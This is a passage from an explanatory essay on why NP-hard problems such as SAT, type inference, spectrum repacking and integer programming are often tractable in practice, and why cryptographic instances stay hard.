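Another common method, bounded model checking, looks for bugs in hardware or software. The formula contains one copy of the system's variables for each time step, clauses that connect each step to the next, and the requirement that something goes wrong within, say, 50 steps. Planning formulas are similar, with actions linking the steps and a goal in place of the bug. In package management, each variable records whether to install a particular version of a program. If p needs q or r, the formula contains (¬p ∨ q ∨ r), and if p can't coexist with s, it contains (¬p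 ∨ ¬s).

Premise 2 is well supported for industrial instances. A logic gate connects to only a few wires and most packages depend on only a few others, so the clauses are short and mostly link variables from the same part of the design. Model checking and planning formulas also repeat nearly the same clauses at every time step.

### Results from recent competitions

The annual SAT Competition gives sequential solvers 5,000 seconds per formula. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sequential winner solved 306 of 400 formulas, leaving 23.5% unsolved. The best solver on a cloud cluster solved 356, leaving 11% unsolved. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sequential winner solved 327 of 400, leaving 18% unsolved. The organisers listed 62 of the 2025 formulas as having no known answer.

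More hardware helps only modestly. SAtRes, the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the sequential winner solved 276 formulas in 2026. Mallob solved 301 with 800 processor cores and 200 seconds per formula. It solved 9% more formulas using up to 32 times as much processor time, although the two solvers also differed in other ways.

A single solver can leave a larger share of several years' formulas unsolved. *SAT-ACT* (2026) tested the solver CaDiCaL on the 1,200 main-track formulas from 2023 to 2025, in its standard form and with a neural network guiding its decisions. There were 411 formulas (34%) that neither version solved.

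These figures don't measure how often solvers fail across industry as a whole, because the SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page lists a request for teams to submit mostly new formulas of medium difficulty, and the sets also include mathematical puzzles. They are still evidence against the claim from the 2009 workshop that solvers easily handle every formula that arises naturally.

Researchers also disagree about how much solvers have improved. Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who introduced one of the first CDCL solvers, have both said there had been no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Biere (2023) disputed this by running 24 past winners on the same hardware and the same formulas, and concluded that solvers keep getting faster. Both claims could be true, since many small improvements can add up without a major breakthrough.

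### Backdoors and treewidth

Two of the older explanations come with mathematical guarantees. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, leave an easy formula, so a formula with a backdoor of ten variables reduces to at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 easy ones. Treewidth measures how closely the network of variables resembles a tree, and when treewidth is small, an algorithm can work through the formula piece by piece. But industrial formulas often have large treewidth and are easy anyway, and their backdoors can be large or small. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither treewidth nor backdoor size correlates strongly with CDCL running time. Even where treewidth is small, the algorithm that exploits it isn't CDCL, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the solvers whose success needs explaining.

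### Community structure

Much of the research over the past 15 years or so has been about community structure. Researchers measure it on a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same clause. A community is a group of variables with many connections to each other and few to the rest.

Modularity, Q, measures how well a graph divides into communities. For a given division,

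Q = Σ [(share of all edges that lie inside C) − (share of all edge ends that belong to C)²]

where the sum runs over the communities C. The squared term is roughly the share of edges that would fall inside C if the same edge ends were joined at random. The modularity of the graph is the highest Q that any division achieves. With ten communities of equal size and 90% of the edges inside them, Q = 0.9 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.8. If all the variables are in one community, Q is 0.

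In 2012 Carlos Ansótegui, Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy found that most industrial formulas have a clear community structure. Li and colleagues summarise later measurements of this structure as close to 1 for industrial formulas and close to 0 for random ones. This fits the way engineers build large systems out of modules.

Communities might help by letting a solver work on parts of a problem separately. If 100 variables fell into ten groups of ten with no connections between groups, a solver would have to try at most 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 assignments, compared with about 10³⁰ for all 100 variables together. Real communities have some connections between them, but a solver may still be able to do much of its reasoning inside one community at a time.

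In 2014, Zack Newsham and colleagues found that modularity correlated well with solving time. Giráldez-Cru and Levy then built a generator of artificial formulas with adjustable communities. CDCL solvers beat another type of solver on the generator's highly modular formulas and lost to it on the others, just as they beat it on industrial formulas and lose to it on random ones.

### Hard formulas with strong communities

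Correlation doesn't show that communities make formulas easy, and Mull and colleagues proved that high modularity is not enough to make them easy. Their first proof turns any formula into a highly modular one. They add a new variable x and the clause (x ∨ y ∨ z) for every pair of old variables y and z, so that every variable shares a clause with every other. The new clauses don't affect whether the formula has a solution, because setting x to true satisfies all of them. They then make 100 copies with different variable names. Each copy is a perfect community with no outside connections, so the modularity is at least 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. Solving the result is as hard as solving the original, so SAT remains NP-hard for highly modular formulas.

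This construction is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied typical formulas from Giráldez-Cru and Levy's generator, which divides n variables into c equal communities. With probability p, a clause's variables are drawn at random from a single community; otherwise, they are drawn at random from different communities. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c. Mull and colleagues proved that if the number of communities grows more slowly than n^(1/10) and the number of clauses is proportional to n, almost all the unsolvable formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs, so no CDCL solver can be fast on them.

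The proof relies on the fact that, in an ordinary random formula, no small set of variables contains many of the clauses. A contradiction then has to involve many variables at once, which makes proofs of unsatisfiability long. Mull and colleagues showed that one can also produce the generator's formulas by drawing a larger random formula and discarding some of its clauses. Discarding clauses can't increase the number that any set of variables contains, so the argument still works.

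They also ran the solver MiniSat on formulas with a modularity of at least about 0.8. Running time grew exponentially with the size of the communities, even when there were more communities than the theorem allows. The total size of the formula mattered much less. With communities of about 270 variables, formulas with 165,000 variables took about three times as long as formulas with 3,000.

Community structure could still matter despite these results. Mull and colleagues note that it might, for example, reduce the time from 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)). Both are exponential in the sense of the theorem, but at n = 10,000 the first is about 10³⁰ and the second is 1,024. The theorem also can't hold when communities are very small, because then one of them probably contains a contradiction with a short proof.

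### Communities within communities

Since the size of communities seemed to matter, Li and colleagues repeatedly divided each community into smaller ones until no further division increased the modularity. They computed 49 measures of this hierarchy for 10,869 formulas. A statistical model based on these measures could distinguish verification formulas from random, cryptographic and other types with about 99% accuracy.

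A second model explained 83% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time, much more than earlier measures had. It did less well on verification formulas alone (74%) and poorly on cryptographic ones (48%). The researchers left out every formula that took longer than 5,000 seconds to solve, so the model wasn't tested on the hardest cases.

To get closer to a causal test, Li and colleagues generated formulas and varied one feature of the hierarchy at a time. When they increased the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20, solving time rose from about five seconds to over 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a four-level hierarchy raised it from 0.03 seconds to over 5,000. But both changes also make the formula larger, so the effect isn't due to the shape of the hierarchy alone.

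They proved that a sufficiently strict version of hierarchical structure rules out large expanders, the densely interconnected networks that existing proofs of hardness depend on, but they could not prove that such formulas are easy. They also found formulas that have good values on several of these measures but no short resolution proofs, because a small, sparse and very hard formula can be part of a larger, well-organised one.

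### Proofs that work through a formula in pieces

Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi surveyed the proposed explanations for the solvers' success in a chapter of Roughgarden's book on worst-case analysis, and treated the question as open. It is still open. Singh and colleagues reviewed the same proposals in 2026 and conclude that no known measure both describes real formulas and guarantees short proofs that a solver can find.

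Their own proposal, the proofdoor, covers one kind of formula from circuit verification. The idea is to divide an unsolvable formula into k pieces and go through them in order. After each piece, one keeps only a summary of what the pieces so far imply about variables that appear again later. Suppose each summary has at most c clauses, each of those clauses depends on at most s clauses of the previous summary, and each piece has pathwidth at most w. Then there is a resolution proof whose length is at most proportional to

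n · k · c · 3^(w + s)

This is polynomial in n if w and s grow no faster than log n, and k and c no faster than n.

Singh and colleagues proved that such a division exists for formulas that check whether a circuit gives the same result for x + y as for y + x in floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions. These formulas have large pathwidth as a whole, so the older theory would not have predicted short proofs. But the choice of pieces matters, because for some arithmetic circuits a natural-looking division requires exponentially large summaries while another works well.

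The guarantee for solvers is also limited, because it assumes a CDCL solver that makes the right choice at each step. Real solvers make these choices by rules of thumb, and they perform poorly on multiplier circuits even where short proofs exist. So proofdoors explain why some industrial formulas have short proofs, but only partly explain why solvers find them.

### Writing a solver for each source

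Formulas from different sources can be easy for different reasons, so there may be no single explanation. Some are easy because of symmetry, where swapping certain variables leaves the formula unchanged and the solver needs to examine only one of the equivalent cases. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a way to exploit symmetries before solving starts. It improved CaDiCaL's score on the 2025 competition formulas by 22%, and a solver that used the paper's tool won the main track in 2026.

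Green, Le Goues and Brown took this much further in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). They used formulas from 189 families, each a set of formulas with the same origin. For each family, they gave an AI coding agent 80% of the formulas and asked it to write a solver from scratch, then tested the solver on the remaining 20%. Writing a solver took an hour and a half and cost $37 on average.

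The specialised solvers were on average five times as fast as leading general-purpose ones, including the time to check their answers. In 14% of the families, they were at least 100 times as fast. In 64%, they matched or beat whichever of four past competition winners did best on that family.

Many of these solvers reconstruct the original problem and then solve it by other means. In one family of instances, the question is whether a certain number of rooks fit on a chessboard without attacking each other. The specialised solver reconstructs the chessboard from the clauses, counts the rows and shows that there are more rooks than rows. CDCL solvers rely on resolution instead of counting, and resolution proofs of facts like this are exponentially long. Similarly, a CDCL solver can take exponential time on a system of parity constraints that Gaussian elimination solves quickly.

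This strongly supports premise 3. The formulas had structure that came from their source, general-purpose solvers failed to use much of it, and an agent found an algorithm that could use it. Testing on withheld formulas also guards against solvers that merely store answers. But some of the families are mathematical puzzles, not industrial problems, and a large speed-up on formulas of a given size doesn't show how the running time grows with size.

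### Travelling salesman records

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is also NP-hard, yet large instances have been solved exactly. In 2006 a team including David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip. The computation took the equivalent of about 136 years on a single processor.

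A much larger problem is to find the shortest tour of 1,904,711 places around the world. Keld Helsgaun's best tours are about 7.5 million kilometres long and within about 0.05% of a proven lower bound, so a better tour could save at most about 3,600 kilometres. Nobody has proved that any tour is the shortest.

Human design explains less of these records than it might seem to, because good heuristics also come within a few percent of the shortest tour when the cities are scattered at random. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that, for any set of points in the plane, an algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour in polynomial time. Nearly shortest tours are therefore easy to find whenever the distances between cities are ordinary straight-line distances.

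## Languages, markets and institutions built to avoid hard instances

Designers usually have to check that their designs work, and someone has to find the fault when one breaks. Designers tend to simplify or abandon designs they can't understand. This is a reason to expect human designs to have the kind of structure premise 3 needs, which makes instances easy as well as regular. Ciphers are an exception, since their makers want some questions about them to be hard to answer.

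### Simon's watchmakers

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that complex things tend to consist of parts within parts because such things are easier to build. In his parable, Hora and Tempus each make watches of 1,000 pieces, and phone calls keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora first makes groups of ten pieces that hold together, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, and an interruption destroys only the current one.

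If each added piece carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus completes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora completes about nine in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, but the exact ratio is closer to 2,000. Adding n pieces in a row without interruption takes (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 steps on average, which is about 2.3 million for Tempus and 10.6 for each of Hora's assemblies. Simon's estimate is too high because he counted five pieces of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts include all ten.

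Detecting partial progress makes a search easier in the same way. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings per dial has 10²⁰ combinations, so a thief would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 500.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out between rooms. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest. Simon thought economies were similar, because the price of a good depends mostly on a few other prices and on some overall averages. He considered household consumption an exception, because it is closely linked to most other parts of the economy.

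The watchmaker argument supports premise 2 better than premise 3. It explains why complex systems have modules, but problems involving modular systems can still be hard, as Mull and colleagues proved for SAT formulas with strong community structure. Simon also conceded that complex systems without a hierarchy might exist and go largely unnoticed.

### Type inference in ML

ML is a family of programming languages that began in the late 1970s. Every expression in ML has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from text to whole numbers", and the compiler works out the types without the programmer declaring them. This process, called type inference, catches many mistakes before the program runs.

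For years, researchers believed that type inference was fast on every program. John Mitchell, in *complexity of ML typing*, apologised for a "gross error" in a 1988 paper with Robert Harper, which had described it as taking linear time. A few lines of code show the problem:

```
let x0 = fun z -> z in
let x1 = (x0, x0) in
let x2 = (x1, x1) in
let x3 = (x2, x2) in
x3
```

The first line defines a function that returns its input unchanged. Its type is a → a, where a can be any type. The second line makes a pair of these functions, with type (a → a) × (b → b). The type needs two different letters because the program might use one copy on numbers and the other on text. The type of x2 needs four, and that of x3 needs eight. If the program continued to x30, the type of x30 would need over a billion.

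Deciding whether a program has a valid type can also take exponential time. Mairson proved this in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time* (1990), using another kind of doubling. If f carries out one step of a computation, then g(y) = f(f(y)) carries out two. Applying g twice in the next definition gives four steps, and 40 such definitions give about a trillion. Mairson used this to turn any exponential-time computation into a short ML program that has a valid type exactly when the computation accepts its input. Assaf Kfoury, Jerzy Tiuryn and Paweł Urzyczyn proved the same result at about the same time by other methods. Unlike NP-hardness, this result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproven conjecture.

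The effect appears in very small programs. Mairson tested one with five nested definitions on a 1980s workstation. Type inference took over two minutes and 60 megabytes of memory, and the computer had printed 173 pages of the type when the output was cut off.

Yet ML compilers are fast on the programs people write. McAllester (2003), in *A Logical Algorithm for ML Type Inference*, gave conditions that explain why. One is a limit on the arity and order of a program's functions, meaning how many inputs they take and how far they take other functions as inputs. The other concerns scheme depth, d, which measures how deeply a program nests general-purpose definitions inside one another. For a program of length n that satisfies the first condition, inference takes time proportional to at most

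n · α(n) + d · n

where α(n) grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any program that could ever exist. McAllester argued that d will not exceed 5 in practical programs, even those with hundreds of layers of modules. With d = 5, a program of a million symbols needs about nine million steps, ignoring constant factors.

The doubling program is slow because its types are huge. It isn't deeply nested in this sense, since each definition comes after the previous one instead of inside it. Pottier and Rémy, in *The Essence of ML Type Inference*, observe that types in real programs usually stay small, partly because programmers can name a complicated data structure and then refer to it by that name. Programmers also have a reason to keep types small, because they need to know a value's type to use it, and a type with a thousand parts is hard to understand.

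This is one of the clearest cases for the structure argument. The worst case is provably exponential, a theorem identifies features that make a program easy, and people write programs with those features because they need to understand them. The weakest part is the evidence that real programs have these features, which comes mostly from experience. Pottier and Rémy mention some programs with large types that slow compilers down. Generated code has less need for readable types, so it may be harder.

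### The broadcast-spectrum auction

In 2016 and 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to mobile internet companies. It raised $19.8 billion and paid $10.05 billion of that to 175 broadcasters. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with each other. Deciding whether a set of stations fits into the available channels is NP-complete, because it is a generalised form of graph colouring, with channels as the colours.

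The FCC offered each station a price for its rights and lowered the offer step by step. A station that refused an offer left the auction and kept a place on the air. Before lowering an offer, the FCC's software checked whether that station could still fit on the air alongside the stations that had already left the auction. If the station couldn't fit, its price stopped falling. One auction could require tens of thousands of these checks, and each had to finish within about a minute.

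Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2018) describe SATFC, the solver they built for these checks, in *Deep Optimization For Spectrum Repacking*. The FCC had data on interference between 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada, so the team could prepare for this particular network. Each check also started from a valid arrangement and added one station. In simulations, the new station fitted without moving any others in more than 97% of checks for the main frequency band.

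For the remaining checks, SATFC could first try rearranging only the new station's neighbours. It also stored earlier results for reuse, because if a set of stations fits, every subset fits too. An automatic search through designs with 191 adjustable settings selected eight complementary solvers to run in parallel. On 10,000 of the harder checks from simulated auctions, SATFC solved 96.03% within a minute. The best of 20 existing SAT solvers solved 79.96%, and all 20 running together solved 81.58%.

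When a check timed out, the software assumed that the station didn't fit, so a timeout couldn't cause interference. But that station's price then stopped falling too early, so the FCC might pay more than necessary. Newman and colleagues simulated national auctions with different solvers to estimate these costs. The table includes the easy checks. The greedy method tests only whether a station fits without moving any others.

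| Solver | Checks solved | Payments relative to SATFC | Broadcasting value lost relative to SATFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.902% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PicoSAT | 99.765% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Gurobi | 99.743% | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| Greedy method | 98.031% | 3.55 | 2.85 |

PicoSAT failed on only about one more check in 700 than SATFC did, but using it raised average payments by $987 million. So the rare hard instances can matter a great deal even if nearly all instances are easy. A later simulation study, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues), found a smaller effect: using the best existing solver instead of SATFC raised both payments and the value lost by 22% to 45%. The people who evaluated the auction had also helped create it. Kevin Leyton-Brown and Neil Newman worked on SATFC, and Milgrom and Segal (2019) disclose that they were on the team that advised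 the FCC on the auction's design.

The auction format also avoided the much harder problem of finding the most valuable arrangement of stations, which a standard alternative, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, requires. Newman and colleagues couldn't solve this problem for the whole country, even with several days of computing. They could solve it for 218 stations around New York, where the FCC's format with SATFC lost only 4.8% more broadcasting value than the optimum and cost 24% less than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction.

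### If a laptop can't find the equilibrium

The computer scientist Kamal Jain is credited with saying that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. In a market, an equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand for every good. People also apply the remark to Nash equilibria, in which no player of a game can do better by changing strategy alone.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random between strategies. Because one always exists, NP-completeness is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Theorists instead use PPAD, a class of problems in which a particular combinatorial principle guarantees a solution (Goldberg 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in this class. In *The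 Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou take this as evidence that players of some games would take prohibitively long to reach one.

The difficulty of finding a market equilibrium can depend on where buyers get their money. Suppose every buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, such as two wheels per frame. If buyers start with fixed amounts of money, an algorithm can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. If they pay by selling goods they own, so that their budgets depend on the prices, even finding an approximate equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD.

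Jain's remark is a version of the extended Church–Turing thesis, since a computer could in principle simulate the traders. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a market may involve millions of people who each know things about their own needs that nobody has entered into a laptop. A more defensible claim is that if no efficient algorithm can find the equilibria of some family of markets, then those markets can't all reach equilibrium quickly.

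This is compatible with two views of real markets. They may settle because their problems are easy, perhaps for the reason Simon gave, that most prices depend closely on only a few others, or they may not settle. Rabani and Schulman (2016) study how fast prices converge, and point out that slowly fading fluctuations can be expected to persist because outside events keep restarting them.

An experiment by Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues is evidence against the view that markets avoid hard problems. Participants traded three indivisible goods, so choosing the best purchases within a budget was an NP-hard problem. Market prices pushed these problems towards the most difficult instances. A possible reason is that if one combination of goods were obviously the best, people with the same tastes would all want it, and its price would rise until the choice was no longer obvious. Bossaerts and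 colleagues conjecture that the difficulty helps markets to settle, because people who put different amounts of effort into finding the best choice end up buying different things. But problems with three goods are small, so the experiment can't show what happens as markets grow.

### What designers give up

Making a system easy to reason about usually means giving something up. Pottier and Rémy note that type inference is undecidable for System F, a type system that can express everything ML's can and more. McAllester reported in a 1996 announcement, *Hindley-Milner type inference in pseudo-linear time*, that allowing a richer kind of recursive type makes inference PSPACE-hard, even for programs with only very simple functions. ML's designers therefore got fast inference partly by limiting what programmers can express. The LessWrong post *A reckless introduction to Hindley-Milner type inference*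 describes this as a trade-off between how easily one can write interesting programs in a language and how much one can say about them afterwards.

In the spectrum auction, some of the difficulty moved into law and regulation. Congress first had to replace a station's right to its current channel with a right to interference-free coverage on some channel. Otherwise, a single station could have blocked a deal by demanding an exorbitant price. The complete auction rules took up 230 pages.

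The auction also shifted some of the difficulty to the bidders, because the FCC let stations accept a smaller payment in exchange for moving to a less desirable frequency band. Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimate that an auction without this option would have cost 23% to 32% more. With only one band, the owner of a single station could have accepted any offer above the station's value and refused any below it, but with several bands no strategy was obviously best, and many owners had little experience of auctions. Only 52% of bids to move to the lowest band succeeded, and 13% of bids to move to the middle one.

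Choosing good rules was also hard. The FCC first tried to clear a large block of frequencies, and reduced its target three times when the mobile companies' bids didn't cover the cost. In the simulations, this raised payments by 4% to 50% compared with starting at the final target. Leyton-Brown and colleagues later found a simple improvement, which is to collect the mobile companies' bids first and stop buying from stations as soon as the cost exceeds them. In simulations with one band, this kept the average extra cost to about 1%. They note that the design was too complex for anyone to consider every variation thoroughly before the auction.

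## Hard instances from engineering, industry and cryptography

Designers can't always avoid hard instances. Nearly every processor contains a circuit that multiplies whole numbers. Its layout is extremely regular, yet general-purpose SAT solvers struggle to prove that a full-sized one works. Companies have planning problems that no solver has been able to solve for years, and cryptographers produce hard instances on purpose.

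### Multiplier circuits

A 64-bit multiplier accepts 2¹²⁸ pairs of numbers, so engineers can't test them all, and arithmetic mistakes can be expensive. In 1994 a division flaw in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2017) mentions multiplication errors that went unnoticed for years in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

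The circuit works like long multiplication. It multiplies every bit of one n-bit number by every bit of the other, which gives n² products, and then adds these in columns. Designs differ mainly in the order of the additions. An array multiplier adds one row at a time, while a Wallace tree adds several rows at once and finishes sooner.

When two circuits are similar, a solver can prove them equivalent by matching their wires, working from the inputs to the outputs. Multipliers of different designs compute the same product through different intermediate sums, so few of their wires match and the solver has to reason about large parts of both circuits at once.

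Engineers who have no trusted circuit to compare a multiplier with can check that it obeys the laws of arithmetic. The most important is the distributive law, x(y + z) = xy + xz. A multiplier that satisfies it and also gives x · 1 = x must multiply correctly, because every positive whole number is a sum of ones. Armin Biere submitted formulas encoding such checks to the 2016 SAT Competition. He reported that no known technique could handle them beyond 12 bits for the distributive law or 16 bits for xy = yx. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of bits.

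Biere suspected that these formulas had no short resolution proofs, in which case no CDCL solver could be fast on them. Beame and Liew proved that short proofs exist. The proofs have length polynomial in n for array multipliers and two other common designs, and n^(O(log n)), which grows only slightly faster, for Wallace trees. They work on one narrow strip of neighbouring columns at a time. Solvers still don't find these proofs, so the obstacle is the search rather than the proof length.

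Algebraic methods avoid this search. They treat true as 1 and false as 0, and turn each gate into an equation. A half adder, for example, adds two bits x and y and outputs a carry c and a sum bit s. The carry is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so c = xy. The sum bit is 1 if exactly one input is 1, so s = x + y − 2xy. The number that the two outputs represent is

2c + s = 2xy + x + y − 2xy = x + y

and the product xy has disappeared.

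To verify a multiplier, a program starts from the equation that the outputs, read as a binary number, should equal the product of the inputs. It replaces each output with the expression for the gate that produces it, and works back towards the inputs. If everything cancels, the circuit is correct. Replacing one gate at a time can create millions of terms, but a program that recognises the adders can keep the expression short by using equations like 2c + s = x + y, where c and s are the carry and sum bits from adding x and y. By 2017, according to Beame and Liew, one algebraic method could verify 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes and 128-bit ones in under two hours.

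Design software optimises a circuit by merging and rewriting gates to make it smaller or faster, which blurs the boundaries between its parts and can hide the adders. In *Avoiding Big Integers*, Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen (2026) tested verification tools on 192 regular 64-bit multipliers and 15 optimised ones with 32 to 128 bits. Two earlier tools that look for familiar arrangements of gates verified all the regular multipliers but failed on some of the optimised ones.

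Their own tool, TalisMan2.0, verified each of the 207 circuits within five minutes. It identifies small adders by what they compute instead of how they look. For larger blocks, it runs sample inputs, guesses an equation that fits the results, and uses a SAT solver to check the guess.

For decades, multipliers were a counterexample to premise 3. They now count only against the stronger claim that general-purpose solvers will find whatever structure an instance has. The algebraic methods work on a multiplier that someone has already separated from the rest of the design. Beame and Liew noted that on ordinary logic, these methods could handle only problems several orders of magnitude smaller than those SAT solvers could handle. So software that mixes multiplication with other logic, as many hashing and encryption programs do, may remain hard for both algebraic methods and SAT solvers.

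### Industrial optimisation

MIPLIB is a public library of integer programs from industry and research. Its maintainers class an instance as easy if a commercial solver can finish it within an hour, hard if it has been solved but not under those conditions, and open if nobody has found a solution and proved it optimal. *MIPLIB 2017* describes how the organisers selected the current collection's 1,065 instances from 5,721 candidates, aiming to include many different kinds.

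MIPLIB publishes a list of names for each category. The file sizes of these lists imply roughly the following numbers:

| Category | November 2018 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 660 (62%) | 745 (70%) |
| Hard | 80 (8%) | 100 (10%) |
| Open | 325 (31%) | 220 (21%) |

So about a third of the open instances were solved in seven years, and nearly all the others have been open for at least that long. Progress on the previous version was somewhat faster. It had 134 unsolved instances when it came out in 2010, and 70 of them were still unsolved at the end of 2018. Instances also become easier after someone first solves them. In March 2024 the maintainers moved 30 instances into the easy category in a single update.

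An open instance may already have a very good solution. The telecommunications instance dano3mip was added to MIPLIB in the 1990s. The library's change log since 2018 lists three improvements to the best known solution for dano3mip, but the last is only about 0.5% better than the first. For a company that needs a workable plan, such an instance is easy in the approximate sense.

Other open instances are hard even to approximate. In kosova1, a school timetabling problem, the best known objective value fell from 357 to 293 and later to 6, so the earlier timetables were very far from optimal. The maintainers had listed another instance, supportcase22, as having no solution until somebody found one.

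Algorithms written for one kind of problem can do much better than general solvers. MIRPLib, a library of problems in which ships must keep ports supplied, reported in 2018 that four of its instances were open in MIPLIB. The best solutions listed there were far worse than those found by specialised algorithms. According to Halfspace, existing SAT solvers were too slow for package managers, which must choose compatible versions of programs, so PubGrub's developers rewrote CDCL from scratch with rules of thumb suited to packages.

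The open instances are therefore evidence against premise 3 for today's solvers. They may have structure that nobody has used yet, as multipliers did. The percentages don't show how often industrial problems are hard, because the organisers chose instances that would be useful for testing solvers.

### Factoring

One can also fix the multiplier's output to some number N and ask which inputs produce it. If N is the product of two large primes, answering this means factoring N, which no known method can do quickly, even though algebra can quickly prove that the circuit multiplies correctly. An instance can therefore have plenty of structure that helps with one question but not another.

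RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on this difficulty. To create a 2,048-bit key, a program draws random 1,024-bit odd numbers until it has found two primes, which takes about 700 attempts on average, and then multiplies them. A computer does this in a second or less. The procedure for generating instances is very simple, and whoever runs it knows the factors.

*NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that the problems used in cryptography mostly did not come from the theory of NP-hardness. Factoring probably isn't NP-hard. Cryptographers chose it because its typical instances seem hard, although this depends on how the numbers are chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, and a random number usually has several small factors that are quick to find. RSA keys are hard to factor because the program that generates them is designed to avoid such numbers.

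Progress on factoring has been slow. The 250-digit record for factoring challenge numbers from the company RSA stood from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored one with 260 digits, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Later that month Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, which has 270 digits (896 bits). Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

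The best method known for factoring large numbers, the number field sieve, exploits some structure and is much faster than trying every possible factor. But the standard formula for its running time implies that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, which is why cryptographers have been looking for replacements for RSA.

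### Lattices

The leading replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The learning with errors problem resembles learning parity with noise, but the secret is a list of whole numbers, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number. Suppose the secret is (3, 7) and the divisor is 17. Someone picks random coefficients, say (5, 2), and calculates 5 · 3 + 2 · 7 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 12. They add a small random error and publish the coefficients with the result, perhaps 13.

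The errors again prevent Gaussian elimination from working, and finding the secret amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point. For suitable versions of the problem, theorists have proved that random instances are at least as hard as the worst cases of certain other lattice problems, using a link like the one Miklós Ajtai discovered.

Practical cryptosystems add structure to save space. An unstructured system with 512 unknowns needs a table of 512 × 512 = 262,144 coefficients. ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys, uses a repeating pattern, so 1,024 coefficients determine the whole table in its smallest version. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage all support ML-KEM, and that the most practical attacks ignore its repeating pattern.

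In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. For a fixed number of structured blocks, its running time is n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each block. This grows far more slowly than exponential time. The algorithm doesn't threaten current systems, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The algorithm's advantage appears only as n grows, but the larger versions of ML-KEM add more blocks and keep n at 256.

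Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. The result fits part of the structure argument, because regularities that designers added for efficiency turned out to be exploitable, at least in theory. But learning with errors appears to remain hard without those regularities, and its instances are just as easy to sample.

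### Why cryptography held while other problems became easier

In a 2022 *Communications of the ACM* article on fifty years of the P versus NP problem, Lance Fortnow observed that optimisation and machine learning had already brought many of the benefits expected if P equalled NP, while cryptography, which a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would break, had remained secure. He later called this combination Optiland.

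Cryptographers publish a proposed system, other researchers try to break it, and only systems that survive come into wide use. Many don't. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a finalist in the US competition for new standards, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Experts had designed both systems to be hard to break, but both contained structure that researchers eventually learned to exploit.

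Cryptography therefore violates premise 3. Unlike programmers, who produce readable programs by keeping designs they can understand, cryptographers keep designs that nobody can analyse well enough to break.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

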